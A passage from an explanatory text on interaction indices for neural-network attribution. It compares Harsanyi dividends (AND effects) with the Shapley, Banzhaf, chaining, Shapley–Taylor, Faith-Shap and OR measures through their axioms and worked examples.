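Every game is the sum of the terms d(T) · u_T over all non-empty T ⊆ N, where d(T) is the dividend of T and u_T its unanimity game. Each term equals d(T) when every player in T is present and 0 otherwise, so interaction distribution gives d(T) to T and nothing to any other set. By linearity, the effect of S in the whole game is the sum of its effects in the separate terms. Only the term for T = S contributes, so the effect is d(S). Any index that satisfies linearity and interaction distribution must therefore equal the dividend on every set in every game.

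For the running example, the sum is 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 2u₁₂ + 3u₁₃. The pair {1, 2} gets an interaction of −2 from the term −2u₁₂ and 0 from each of the others.

Li and Zhang's linearity axiom covers sums of games but not multiplication by a constant. The proof still works because the interaction distribution axiom holds for every constant c.

Neither linearity nor interaction distribution is enough alone. With three variables there are seven non-empty sets and seven outputs, so a linear index has 7 × 7 = 49 coefficients, and linearity leaves all of them free. Interaction distribution covers only games with a single dividend, so a rule that returned the correct effect in those games and zeros in every other game would satisfy it.

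Since the two axioms already force the index to be the dividend, the other five hold automatically. Efficiency is the matching property for T = N. Anonymity holds because the alternating sum uses the sizes of sets and ignores the players' numbers, and symmetry follows from anonymity. For recursion, we split the sum for S ∪ {i} into the terms that contain i and the terms that do not:

I(S ∪ {i}) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) [ v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L) ] over all L ⊆ S.

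If i is a dummy variable, the bracket always equals v({i}), and the signs add up to 0 whenever S is non-empty, which proves the dummy axiom. Ren and colleagues write out all seven proofs, but five of the axioms follow from the other two, so the seven are not independent reasons to trust the dividend.

### Does interaction distribution assume the answer?

The axiom specifies the index on every member of a basis, which is enough to determine a linear rule. Anyone who prefers a different linear index would therefore have to reject the axiom.

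The original version of interaction distribution assumes less. Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal introduced it in *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series* and used it alongside the standard Shapley axioms of linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. Their Shapley–Taylor interaction index assigns effects to groups of up to k players, with k chosen by the researcher. As Gevaert and Saeys state it, the axiom requires only that, in the unanimity game for T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k members has effect 0. It does not fix the effect of T itself, or of groups that include players from outside T.

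When k = n, the dummy and efficiency axioms fill these gaps. In the unanimity game for T, a player outside T adds 0 to every coalition, so the dummy axiom gives effect 0 to any group containing such a player. (For a group of one, this requires the usual game-theoretic form of the axiom, which also sets the index of a dummy player i to v({i}), here 0.) The original axiom gives 0 to every smaller group inside T, so efficiency gives the full amount to T, the only group left. The version in Li and Zhang's list thus combines the original axiom with the consequences of dummy and efficiency for unanimity games.

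Even the original axiom involves a choice. In the "take it easy" example, "take" and "it" have no joint effect while "easy" is masked. When "easy" is present, including both words raises the output by 3, and including only one of them changes nothing. Under interaction distribution, the pair has an effect of 0 because the effect belongs only to the complete phrase. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair 1.5, the average of the two situations. Both numbers describe the model correctly. An argument for the AND interaction would be more persuasive if it did not simply stipulate the 0. Game theorists had worked on more general axioms before anyone applied dividends to neural networks.

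### What linearity, dummy and symmetry leave open

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) starts from the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms, none of which involves unanimity games. Its symmetry axiom is what Li and Zhang call anonymity, and its linearity axiom includes multiplication by constants. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, 2006) restates and builds on these results.

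The results use the *marginal interaction* of S in the presence of T, where T contains no member of S:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L) over all L ⊆ S.

The marginal interaction in a context T, which is a set of players, is the alternating sum that defines the dividend, but with the players in T always present. The dividend is the marginal interaction in the empty context. For a single player i, the marginal interaction is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), the amount that i adds to T. For a pair, it is the change in one player's contribution when the other joins. In the phrase example, the marginal interaction of "take" and "it" is 0 with "easy" masked and 3 with "easy" present.

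Each axiom narrows the possibilities:

- Under linearity, I(v, S) is a weighted sum of the outputs v(T), with any weights at all.
- Adding the dummy axiom makes it a weighted sum of marginal interactions, I(v, S) = Σ p_T · Δ_S v(T) over all T ⊆ N\S.
- Adding symmetry makes each weight p_T depend only on the sizes of S, T and N.

The step from outputs to marginal interactions has a short proof. Let i be a player in S, let T be a non-empty set without i, and let T and T ∪ {i} be worth 1 and every other coalition 0. Adding player i never changes a coalition's worth, so the index of S is 0 by the dummy axiom, and the weights on v(T) and v(T ∪ {i}) must sum to zero. Since this holds for every i in S, the weights alternate in sign as they do in a marginal interaction, leaving one free weight per context.

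A pair among ten variables has 2⁸ = 256 contexts, each with a free weight. Symmetry reduces these to nine weights, one for each possible number of other variables present. The three axioms so far don't limit the size or sign of these weights. For example, an index could multiply the marginal interaction in the full context by −100, ignore every other context, and still satisfy all three axioms on that pair. It would give "take" and "it" an effect of −300.

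Grabisch and Roubens reached specific indices by adding a recursive axiom, which determines the index of every larger group from the indices of single players. Recursion leads to the Shapley interaction index if each single player's index is its Shapley value, and to the dividend if it is v({i}), so the choice between the two depends entirely on the starting values. Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom "rather technical" and avoid it. The version in Li and Zhang's list has a further weakness, since it uses the dividend's own alternating sum to define the effect of S "with i always present".

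### From arbitrary weights to averages

Fujimoto and colleagues replace these assumptions with five others, which turn the arbitrary weights into averages.

*Additivity* is linearity without multiplication by constants. If two networks each score a review and a program adds the scores, the effects add too.

*Monotonicity* requires that no single player have a negative index in a game where adding a player never lowers the worth of any coalition. The running example is such a game, and its single effects are 2, 2 and 0. The axiom does not apply to pairs, so the pair {1, 2} may still have an effect of −2.

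*k-monotonicity* extends the idea to groups. For k ≥ 2, a game is k-monotone if every group of 2 to k players has a marginal interaction of at least 0 in every context. The axiom requires the index of such a game to be at least 0 for all groups of those sizes. A market with one left and one right glove, which sell together for a dollar, is k-monotone for every k. The running example is not even 2-monotone, because variables 1 and 2 are substitutes.

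The *dummy partnership* axiom treats some groups as if they were single players. A partnership is a group that adds nothing to any coalition of outsiders unless all its members are present. It is a dummy partnership if the complete group also adds the same amount to every such coalition. For example, "take it easy" is a dummy partnership if the phrase adds 3 whatever other words are present and its fragments add nothing. The axiom then sets the index of the phrase to 3 and the index of any larger group that contains the whole phrase to 0. A single dummy player is a dummy partnership of one, so this axiom includes the dummy axiom.

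*Symmetry* again means that the players' numbers make no difference.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that if an index satisfies additivity, monotonicity, k-monotonicity and dummy partnership, then its value for S is a weighted average of the marginal interactions of S. The formula is the same as before, but the weights are now at least 0 and add up to 1, so we can read the index as the expected joint effect of S in a randomly chosen context. Such an index is called *probabilistic*. Theorem 4.2 adds symmetry, which makes the weights depend only on set sizes.

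The proof first recovers linearity. Additivity determines the index of any rational multiple of a game from the index of the game itself. For an irrational multiple λ of a unanimity game, we can choose rational numbers just above and just below λ. A unanimity game with a positive multiplier is monotone and k-monotone for every k, so its index cannot be negative. The index for λ therefore lies between the indices for the two rational numbers, which we can make as close together as we like. Since unanimity games form a basis, the index is linear, and Grabisch and Roubens's formula applies.

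The weights add up to 1. In the unanimity game for S, the marginal interaction of S is 1 in every context, so the index equals the sum of the weights. S is also a dummy partnership worth 1 in this game, so the index is 1.

To see that no weight is negative, take S = {1, 2} in a game with three players. Let p be the weight for the empty context and q the weight for the context {3}. Suppose any one player is worth 1, any two are worth 3, and all three are worth 5. The pair's marginal interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 without player 3 and 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0 with player 3, so the index is p. Every pair has these same two marginal interactions, so the game is 2-monotone and p cannot be negative. If instead {1, 2} is worth 2 and all three players are worth 6, with everything else unchanged, the pair's marginal interactions become 0 and 1. The game is still 2-monotone and its index is q, so q cannot be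 negative either. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a game of this kind for every S and every context.

These axioms rule out the effect of −300 for "take" and "it", but they allow any value from 0 to 3, depending on how much weight the context with "easy" receives. The AND interaction puts all the weight on the empty context, which gives a value at one end of this range. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give 1.5, the midpoint.

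### The axiom that outsiders do not matter

Fujimoto and colleagues pick out one end of the range with the *internal interaction axiom*. Let v^S be the game v restricted to the players in S, so that nobody else ever takes part. The axiom is

I(v, S) = I(v^S, S).

In the running example, {1, 3} must have the same effect as in a game with only those two players, where v(1) = 2, v(3) = 0 and v(13) = 5. By their Theorem 4.9, the dividend, also called the Möbius transform, is the only index that satisfies additivity, monotonicity, k-monotonicity, dummy partnership, symmetry and the internal axiom.

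The phrase example contains most of the proof. In a game with only "take" and "it", every coalition is worth 0, so the pair's index is 0. In the full game, the pair's index is 3q, where q is the weight for the context with "easy". The axiom requires these two indices to be equal, so q = 0.

For larger games, we start with the unanimity game for N. In this game, a smaller set S has a marginal interaction of 1 when all players outside S are present and 0 in every other context. The game restricted to S is worth 0, so the full context must have weight 0. We then use unanimity games for smaller and smaller sets containing S to show that the other nonempty contexts also have weight 0, from largest to smallest. This leaves only the empty context, with weight 1.

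Three of the assumptions are enough if we start from full linearity. The restricted game v^S has no players outside S, so the only possible context is the empty set. By Grabisch and Roubens's formula, the index is therefore a constant multiple of the dividend, and dummy partnership sets the constant to 1. Symmetry is then unnecessary, and monotonicity and k-monotonicity are needed only to derive linearity from additivity.

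The internal axiom is less open than interaction distribution to the objection that it assumes the answer, because it contains no alternating signs and does not mention unanimity games. But it requires a fixed context, the empty one, in which every player outside S is absent. Fujimoto and colleagues also give the opposite axiom, in which every outsider is present, and it singles out a different index. They remark that any other fixed context would work as well. In game theory the empty context is a coalition acting alone, but in a language model it is a text with almost every word masked, and a researcher may reasonably care more about what two words do in the sentence as written.

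### Two meanings of efficiency

Gevaert and Saeys arrange the axioms in a taxonomy with the same levels. Linear indices are the widest class, followed by weighted sums of marginal interactions, weighted averages, and averages whose weights depend only on size. Further axioms then select individual indices, and at this level "efficiency" becomes ambiguous.

In economics, efficiency usually means that the indices of the single players add up to v(N). The Shapley interaction index satisfies this, since it gives single players their Shapley values. The dividends do not, because in the running example the single effects are 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4 instead of 5. They satisfy *interaction efficiency* instead, which means that the dividends of all groups, including single players, add up to v(N). Gevaert and Saeys argue that each version suits its own field. If players have already received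 all of v(N) as individuals, it makes no sense to pay them again as pairs. In an explanation of a model, single effects and group effects are separate parts of the output, so it makes sense that they add up to the total together.

Interaction efficiency can replace the internal axiom. Suppose that an index is a weighted average of marginal interactions for groups of every size, as in Theorem 4.1. In the unanimity game for T, every marginal interaction is 0 or 1, so no group has a negative index, and T has an index of 1. Interaction efficiency requires the indices to add up to 1, so every other group must have an index of 0. This is the interaction distribution axiom, which together with linearity implies that the index is the dividend.

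Assigning each player its Shapley value and every larger group zero also satisfies interaction efficiency, but this is not a counterexample. The pair {1, 2} gets an index of 0 in its own unanimity game, where a weighted average would have to be 1.

Gevaert and Saeys also warn that several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict one another in practice. The axioms constrain what a researcher computes from v but do not determine how the researcher builds v from the model.

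### Models with continuous inputs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn drop the assumption that the model is a set function. Their model F takes a list of real numbers x, and they compare it with a baseline x′. With x_T again denoting the masked input that keeps T, they define the *synergy function* of S as

φ_S(F)(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F(x_T) over all T ⊆ S.

At a fixed input, this is the dividend. When x varies, each group has a function instead of a single number. For F(x₁, x₂) = a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with zero as the baseline for both features, the constant a belongs to the empty set, bx₁² to feature 1, c·sin x₂ to feature 2, and dx₁x₂² to the pair.

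They prove that this is the only way to assign effects to groups of every size that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the effects of the non-empty groups add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Null feature: if F does not depend on a feature, every group that contains it has effect 0.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if S has effect 0 in a function G, then adding G to F does not change the effect of S.
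- Baseline test for interactions: if varying the features in S never changes the output while all other features are at their baseline values, then S has effect 0.

The linearity axiom here is weaker than the usual one, because it covers only functions in which S has no effect.

One can prove uniqueness for a non-empty group S by writing F as the sum of its synergy functions. The synergy function of a group T depends only on the features in T, and it is 0 whenever any of them is at its baseline. Suppose T is not S. If S has a feature outside T, the null feature axiom gives S an effect of 0 in T's synergy function. If S is a smaller group inside T, the function stays at 0 when only the features in S leave their baselines, so the baseline test gives S an effect of 0. By linearity, we can remove all of these functions from F without changing the effect of S, which leaves only the synergy function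 of S. Every other group has an effect of 0 in that function, so by completeness that function's whole value belongs to S.

The baseline test has the same role here as the internal axiom in Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem, but it is a weaker assumption. The internal axiom makes the effect of S depend only on what S does on its own, while the baseline test applies only when S does nothing on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the test on the grounds that the baseline is supposed to represent absence, so if the features in S have no effect while all the others are absent, they do not interact "in and of themselves". They add that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that this kind of explanation may not suit those models.

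### How the axioms compare with the matching property

Each route to the dividend has an assumption that excludes the other indices.

| Route | Assumption that excludes other indices | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang's list | A model that responds only to one complete group has one effect, on that group | Linearity |
| Original interaction distribution, k = n | In such a model, smaller groups inside that group have effect 0 | Linearity, dummy, efficiency |
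| Fujimoto and colleagues | Players outside S do not influence the effect of S | Linearity, dummy partnership |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | A group that does nothing on its own has effect 0 | Completeness, null feature, limited linearity |

All four assumptions in the middle column prevent S from receiving credit for what its members do only together with players outside S. Supporters of the Shapley interaction index want to give that credit, so the axioms cannot settle the dispute for them. The theorems show that there is little else to disagree about, since the index also satisfies linearity and the dummy partnership axiom.

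The matching property contains the same assumption, because it is equivalent to interaction efficiency and the internal axiom together when both hold for every set of players. By the internal axiom, the effect of S is the same in the full game as in the game restricted to any T that contains S. By interaction efficiency, the effects of the subsets of T in that restricted game add up to v(T). Their effects in the full game therefore also add up to v(T), which is the matching property. Shapley values recomputed for each masked input satisfy efficiency, but they change when players are added, which violates the internal axiom.

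This argument does not assume linearity, dummy or symmetry, which all follow from matching. Matching also applies to one network at a time, whereas linearity relates the effects in different games, so no test on a single network can confirm it. Anyone who already wants the triggered effects to add up to the output on every masked input therefore doesn't need the axioms to prove uniqueness.

The axioms show what is lost by choosing a different interaction index. In the "take it easy" example, the Shapley interaction index gives 1 to each word, 1.5 to each pair and 3 to the whole phrase. These values add up to 10.5, but the phrase raises the model's score by 3.

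## Why do other interaction measures give different numbers?

The Shapley interaction index of "take" and "it" is 1.5 because it includes half of the AND effect of all three words. Other indices include a different fraction. Every index of a set S is a weighted sum of the AND effects of S and of the larger sets that contain it, so the indices differ only in their weights.

### Where the weights come from

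These indices average the marginal interaction of S over random contexts. Grabisch and colleagues show that the marginal interaction of S in a context C is the sum of the AND effects of S ∪ L over all L ⊆ C. The AND effect of a larger set T containing S therefore counts towards S exactly when C contains every member of T outside S.

Let S have s variables and T have t. Suppose that each variable outside S is present with probability x, independently of the others. The context then contains the other t − s members of T with probability x^(t−s), and the average marginal interaction of S is

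Σ d(T) · x^(t−s) over all T ⊇ S,

where d(T) is again the AND effect of T. Each index amounts to a way of choosing x:

- The AND interaction sets x = 0. Only the effect of S itself counts.
- The Banzhaf interaction index sets x = ½, which makes all contexts equally likely. The weight is 1/2^(t−s).
- The Shapley interaction index draws x evenly from the range 0 to 1. The average of x^(t−s) over that range is 1/(t − s + 1).
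- The chaining interaction index favours high values of x, with density s · x^(s−1). The weight is s/t.

The chaining index comes from Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, and has a simpler description. Variables arrive one at a time in random order, and the context consists of the outsiders already there when S becomes complete. All of T is present at that moment only if the last member of T to arrive belongs to S, which has probability s/t. (Marichal and Roubens at one point print the Shapley weight as 1/(t + s − 1). The correct form appears later in the same paper.)

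In all four cases, the index of S is the AND effect of S plus a weighted sum of the AND effects of larger sets containing S. A researcher who knows the index of every set can therefore recover the AND effects by starting with N and working down to smaller sets. For the Banzhaf index, Grabisch and colleagues' formula multiplies the index of each T ⊇ S by (−½)^(t−s) and sums the results. For the Shapley interaction index, the multipliers are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on.

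The Shapley–Taylor index works differently because it has a maximum order k. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proves that groups with fewer than k variables keep their AND effects unchanged, and that the AND effect of a set T of t ≥ k variables is divided equally among the subsets of T with exactly k variables, so each receives 1/C(t, k) of it.

### One four-way effect, five answers

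Suppose a model returns 1 when all four of its variables are present and 0 otherwise. It has a single AND effect of 1, on the full set.

| Measure | Each variable | Each pair | Each triple | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | none | none | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 6 |
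| Chaining | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 8 |

The totals in the last three rows exceed the model's output because the same effect counts towards many overlapping groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that for a single AND effect of 1 among n variables, the Shapley interaction indices of the pairs alone add up to n/2. They object that no simple correction removes this inflation, since its size depends on the order of the effects in the model.

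Their example is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. The order-2 Shapley–Taylor index gives 1 to each variable and c/3 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. One can restore the right total by subtracting half of a variable's pair indices from its Shapley value, but this leaves each variable with 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6 even though each variable adds 1 on its own. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, which does not follow from their formula and gives the wrong total.)

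Indices can also differ in the sign they give an interaction. In the three-person majority vote, each pair has an AND effect of 1 and the trio has an AND effect of −2. A pair's index is therefore 1 − 2w, where w is the weight the index puts on the trio's effect. The result is 1 for the AND interaction, 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor of order 2, 0 for Shapley and Banzhaf, and −1/3 for chaining.

Dhamdhere and colleagues find the 0 "unexpected" because a majority arises precisely when two people agree, but it is the correct average of 1 and −1. Two voters have a marginal interaction of 1 when the third is absent, because they need each other, and −1 when the third is present, because either of them is enough.

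The measures agree when larger sets of variables have no effects to pass down to smaller ones. In the running example no AND effect involves more than two variables, so every measure in the table gives −2 to {1, 2}, 3 to {1, 3} and 0 to {2, 3}. Game theorists call a game with this property 2-additive. According to *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026), Grabisch introduced this kind of limit as a model of bounded interaction.

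### The Shapley value as shared dividends

For a single variable, s = 1 and the Shapley weight 1/(t − s + 1) becomes 1/t, which is Harsanyi's equal split of each dividend among its members:

Shapley value of i = Σ d(T)/t over all T that contain i.

When variables arrive one at a time in random order, the AND effect of T enters the output when its last member arrives. Each of the t members is equally likely to be last, so on average each contributes 1/t of the effect.

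In the running example, the AND effects are 2 on {1}, 2 on {2}, −2 on {1, 2} and 3 on {1, 3}. The shares are

- variable 1: 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5
- variable 2: 2 − 1 = 1
- variable 3: 1.5

These match the averages over the six orders in which the variables can be added. Variable 3's value is half of its joint effect with variable 1, and variable 2's half of the correction for redundancy lowers its value by 1.

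The same identity arises in climate science, where researchers divide a change in a model's output among several causes. Lunt and colleagues proposed two methods, "shared-interaction" and "linear-sum" (which averages marginal effects), and conjectured in 2021 that they always agree. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves the conjecture by showing that both are the Shapley value.

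### Faith-Shap and the best short formula

The Shapley value is also the answer to a fitting problem. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend that problem from single variables to groups. The researcher chooses a maximum order ℓ and looks for a number E(T) for each group of up to ℓ variables, so that the sums come as close as possible to the model's outputs. The numbers minimise

Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E(T) over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ ]² over all S ⊆ N.

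This is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ in the 0/1 variables, fitted by weighted least squares. For a set of s variables, with s between 1 and n − 1, the weight μ(S) is proportional to

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ].

The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the polynomial must match the model's output on them exactly. Among the other inputs, those with almost everything or almost nothing masked have the most weight. With ℓ = 1, the best fit gives the Shapley value. "Faithful" in the index's full name means the closest fit available at order ℓ, which is weaker than the matching property.

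For the four-way effect, Faith-Shap of order 2 gives −1/5 to each variable and 3/10 to each pair. The negative numbers look odd for a model that never returns less than 0, but they improve the fit:

| Variables present | Model | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Shapley–Taylor, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's fit has about half the error of Shapley–Taylor's, measured by the weighted squared error that Faith-Shap minimises. For the majority vote, Faith-Shap of order 2 assigns 1/3 to each voter and 0 to each pair, while Shapley–Taylor assigns 0 to each voter and 1/3 to each pair.

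A group's Faith-Shap number also depends on which other groups are allowed. In the four-way example, a pair gets 0.3 when ℓ = 2, −0.2 when ℓ = 3 and 0 when ℓ = 4, although the model stays the same. The number is a coefficient in a particular approximation, so it would be a mistake to read −0.2 as antagonism between two variables.

When ℓ = n, the polynomial has a term for every subset. By uniqueness, the AND effects are then the only coefficients that reproduce all 2ⁿ outputs exactly, so they are the best fit for any positive weights. Shapley–Taylor of order n gives the same result because there are no larger effects to share out. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through a two-variable model in which both indices, at order 2, equal the AND effects. The Shapley, Banzhaf and chaining indices have no maximum order to raise, and they still add shares of larger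 groups' effects to the values for smaller groups.

### An exact account or a short summary

Tsai and colleagues' main example, which shows what a short summary can do, is a task that needs at least two people and has eleven available. Each person adds 1, but each pair loses p because its members may not cooperate. A team of m people produces m − p · m(m − 1)/2 if m is at least 2, and one person alone produces nothing.

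With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap of order 2 gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the values in the rule that generated the numbers. Shapley–Taylor of order 2 gives 0 to each person, because nobody produces anything alone, and +0.1 to each pair, which would suggest that people help one another. With p = 0.2, the full team produces 0, and every Shapley–Taylor value is also 0.

The AND interaction gives a worse summary because it has 2,036 non-zero effects, compared with 66 numbers in the Faith-Shap summary. Each person has an effect of 0, each pair 1.9, each trio −3, each group of four 4, and so on with alternating signs, down to −11 for all eleven. Most of these effects only cancel the consequences of one exception, that a person alone produces nothing. But together they reproduce all 2,048 outputs, while the Faith-Shap summary is nearly right for a team of ten (5.45 instead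 of 5.5) and badly wrong for a team of one (0.95 instead of 0).

The choice of measure depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what the model returns when particular words are missing needs the AND effects, or enough of them. One who wants to know whether two words tend to reinforce each other in the contexts where they occur may prefer an average. Dhamdhere and colleagues used pair indices in this way on a hundred examples from a model that scores film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction that captures the negation had a size equal to 0.778 of the total change in score.

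In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) prefer the Banzhaf index to the other averages. One of their reasons is that software may split "isn't" into "is" and "n't", and this should not change how much influence the word has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "is", "n't" and "terrible" have an AND effect of 1. The Shapley value gives "is" and "n't" 1/3 each, or 2/3 together, but gives "isn't" only 1/2 if it counts as one variable. The Banzhaf value gives "is" and "n't" 1/4 each, which adds up to the 1/2 it gives "isn't". However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the output. Here "is", "n't" and "terrible" get 3/4 in total, although their AND effect is 1.

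*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) traces such conflicts to the interactions themselves, and defines a group's attribution by allocating to it the effects that cover all its variables. AND effects also change when variables merge, but they follow a simple rule. If "is" and "n't" merge into "isn't", the new effect of "isn't" with any other words is the sum of the old effects of those words with "is", with "n't", and with both.

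Patel and colleagues also require an index to rise whenever a group's marginal interactions rise in some context and fall in none. In the model c·x₁x₂x₃, raising c raises the marginal interaction of variables 1 and 2 when variable 3 is present. The pair's Banzhaf index is c/2, which rises with c. (Patel and colleagues print c, which contradicts their definition.) The Shapley–Taylor index of order 3, which here equals the AND interaction, is 0 for the pair for every c. Patel and colleagues consider this a defect, but it matters less to someone who reads all the AND effects, since the effect of the trio is c.

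### Do negative interactions make variables look unimportant?

An index that divides the output among single variables has to put redundancy somewhere. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the Shapley value puts it in the wrong place. They rewrite the value of variable i as what i adds alone plus a weighted sum of its marginal interactions with each other variable j:

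v(i) − v(∅) + Σ w(C) · Δ_{ij} v(C) over all j ≠ i and all contexts C without i and j,

where w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!. If no pair ever has a negative marginal interaction, the game is *convex*, and variables gain more by joining larger groups. Neural networks are generally not convex. Negative terms then pull a variable's value down, and the requirement that all values add up to the output prevents any compensation.

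Their example has eight variables, each 0 or 1:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Variable 8 can contribute 7 and variable 4 only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Any of variables 5 to 8 can supply the first 6 units of the second term, so each gets 1.5, and variable 8 also gets the remaining unit. In the first term, variable 4 gets a quarter of the first unit and all of the remaining 3 units.

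Chang and colleagues propose *Aggregated Positive Interactions* (API), which replaces every negative marginal interaction in the formula with 0. This changes nothing in convex games, but in other games the values no longer add up to the output. In this example, variable 8 gets 7, variable 4 gets 4, and the values of all the variables total 32 for an output of 11. In the running example, API gives 3.5, 2 and 1.5, which total 7 instead of 5 because variables 1 and 2 each receive full credit for the 2 units that either could supply.

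API was more compact than the Shapley methods in experiments. Chang and colleagues divided photographs into 400 patches and restored the patches in order of importance until an image classifier's output was almost the same as for the full picture. This took on average 203 patches with API, 282 with sampled Shapley values and 272 with KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP sometimes did better on another of their tests. These results show that API finds a small sufficient set of patches, which is a different task from dividing credit.

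The Shapley value is still correct in the eight-variable example. Variable 8 has a larger effect than variable 4 on its own, but a smaller one when all the other variables are present, since removing it from the full input lowers the output by 1 and removing variable 4 lowers it by 3. No single score per variable can express both facts. The AND effects record them separately, with 7 for variable 8 alone and negative effects for its overlap with the others.

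There seems to be no published reply to Chang and colleagues. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also questions efficiency, citing experiments by Kwon and Zou, but attributes unreliable Shapley rankings to the linearity axiom. API gives up linearity too, which is awkward in models with two classes. The log odds of one class are the negative of the log odds of the other, so Shapley values and AND effects only change sign when the researcher switches class. API values can also change in size, because the interactions that were negative become positive. In the running example, they go from 3.5, 2 and 1.5 to −1, −1 and 0. Chang and colleagues advise care where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression, and leave the treatment of negative interactions to the user.

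## What is an OR interaction, and does it say anything new?

Written in AND effects alone, the running example needs three numbers (2, 2 and −2) to express a single OR effect. A researcher can also go the other way and write a model's whole output as a sum of OR effects. An OR effect counts when at least one member of its set is present, so the matching property becomes

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ I_or(S) over all S that share a variable with T, for every T ⊆ N.

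Li and Zhang call a measure of OR interactions faithful if it has this property, and they give the only measure that does:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N\L) over all L ⊆ S, for every non-empty S.

Here N\L is the full set of variables without those in L. For one variable and for a pair, the formula amounts to

- I_or(1) = v(N) − v(N\1)
- I_or(12) = [v(N) − v(N\12)] − I_or(1) − I_or(2)

The OR effect of a single variable is the amount by which the output falls when we mask only that variable. The OR effect of a pair is the fall from masking both variables, minus the falls from masking each one alone.

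In the film review, masking "boring" or "disappointing" alone changes nothing, so each word has an OR effect of 0. Masking both removes the drop of 2, so the pair has an effect of −2. In "take it easy", masking any one of the three words lowers the score by 3, and masking more of them lowers it no further. Each word therefore has an OR effect of 3, each pair −3 and the trio 3. The three single effects add up to 9, as they did when we first removed the words one at a time. Adding the effects of the pairs and the trio corrects the double counting and gives 9 − 9 + 3 = 3.

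The constant v(∅) needs separate treatment because no OR effect counts when every variable is masked. The general formula would give −v(N) for the empty set, so Li and Zhang define I_or(∅) as v(∅). Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper on how networks learn interactions assigns the constant to the AND part of the explanation and sets the OR part to 0 on the fully masked input. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) does the same. The choice does not affect the OR effects of non-empty sets.

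### A proof from what goes missing

Every OR effect counts on the full input. If we mask the variables in L, the effects that stop counting are those of the non-empty sets inside L, because any other set still has a member present. The matching property therefore implies

v(N) − v(N\L) = Σ I_or(S) over all non-empty S ⊆ L, for every L ⊆ N.

These equations in turn imply the matching property. When L = N, all the OR effects add up to v(N) − v(∅). When L = N\T, the effects of the sets that share no variable with T add up to v(N) − v(T). Subtracting the second total from the first leaves v(T) − v(∅) for the sets that do share a variable with T, which is the matching property.

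Game theorists call the left-hand side the *dual game*:

v*(L) = v(N) − v(N\L).

It records what the output loses when L is removed. The equations above are the AND matching property for v*, which has exactly one solution. The OR interaction of S in the game v is therefore the Harsanyi dividend of S in the dual game:

I_or(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) [v(N) − v(N\L)] over all L ⊆ S.

The term v(N) is the same for every L, and the signs add up to 0 when S is non-empty, so v(N) cancels. The remaining terms give Li and Zhang's formula.

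Ren and colleagues prove the match directly. They substitute the formula into the sum of OR effects for a given masked input and collect the coefficient of each output, in four cases. The output on that masked input has a coefficient of 1. The output on the fully masked input, which is 0 by their convention, has a coefficient of −1. All the other coefficients cancel by the binomial theorem. This proof shows only that the OR effects reproduce the outputs, whereas the dual game also shows that no other effects do.

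Ren and colleagues also use masking to relate OR interactions to AND interactions. If we treat each variable's baseline value as its normal state and its original value as its masked state, an OR interaction becomes the negative of an AND interaction. This is because "at least one of these words is present" is the denial of "all of these words are absent". They conclude that an OR interaction is a special kind of AND interaction, and Qin and colleagues repeat this in their work on language models.

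The algebra is exact, but some results about AND effects do not automatically hold for OR effects. Ren and colleagues argue that an earlier proof, which shows that networks have few large AND effects under certain conditions, also covers OR effects. This requires the network with its masked and unmasked states swapped to meet those conditions too. One condition limits how far the average output may fall as more variables are masked, and a network can meet it while its swapped version does not.

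### The running example in OR effects

The outputs of the made-up model give the following OR effects. The last column repeats the AND effects for comparison.
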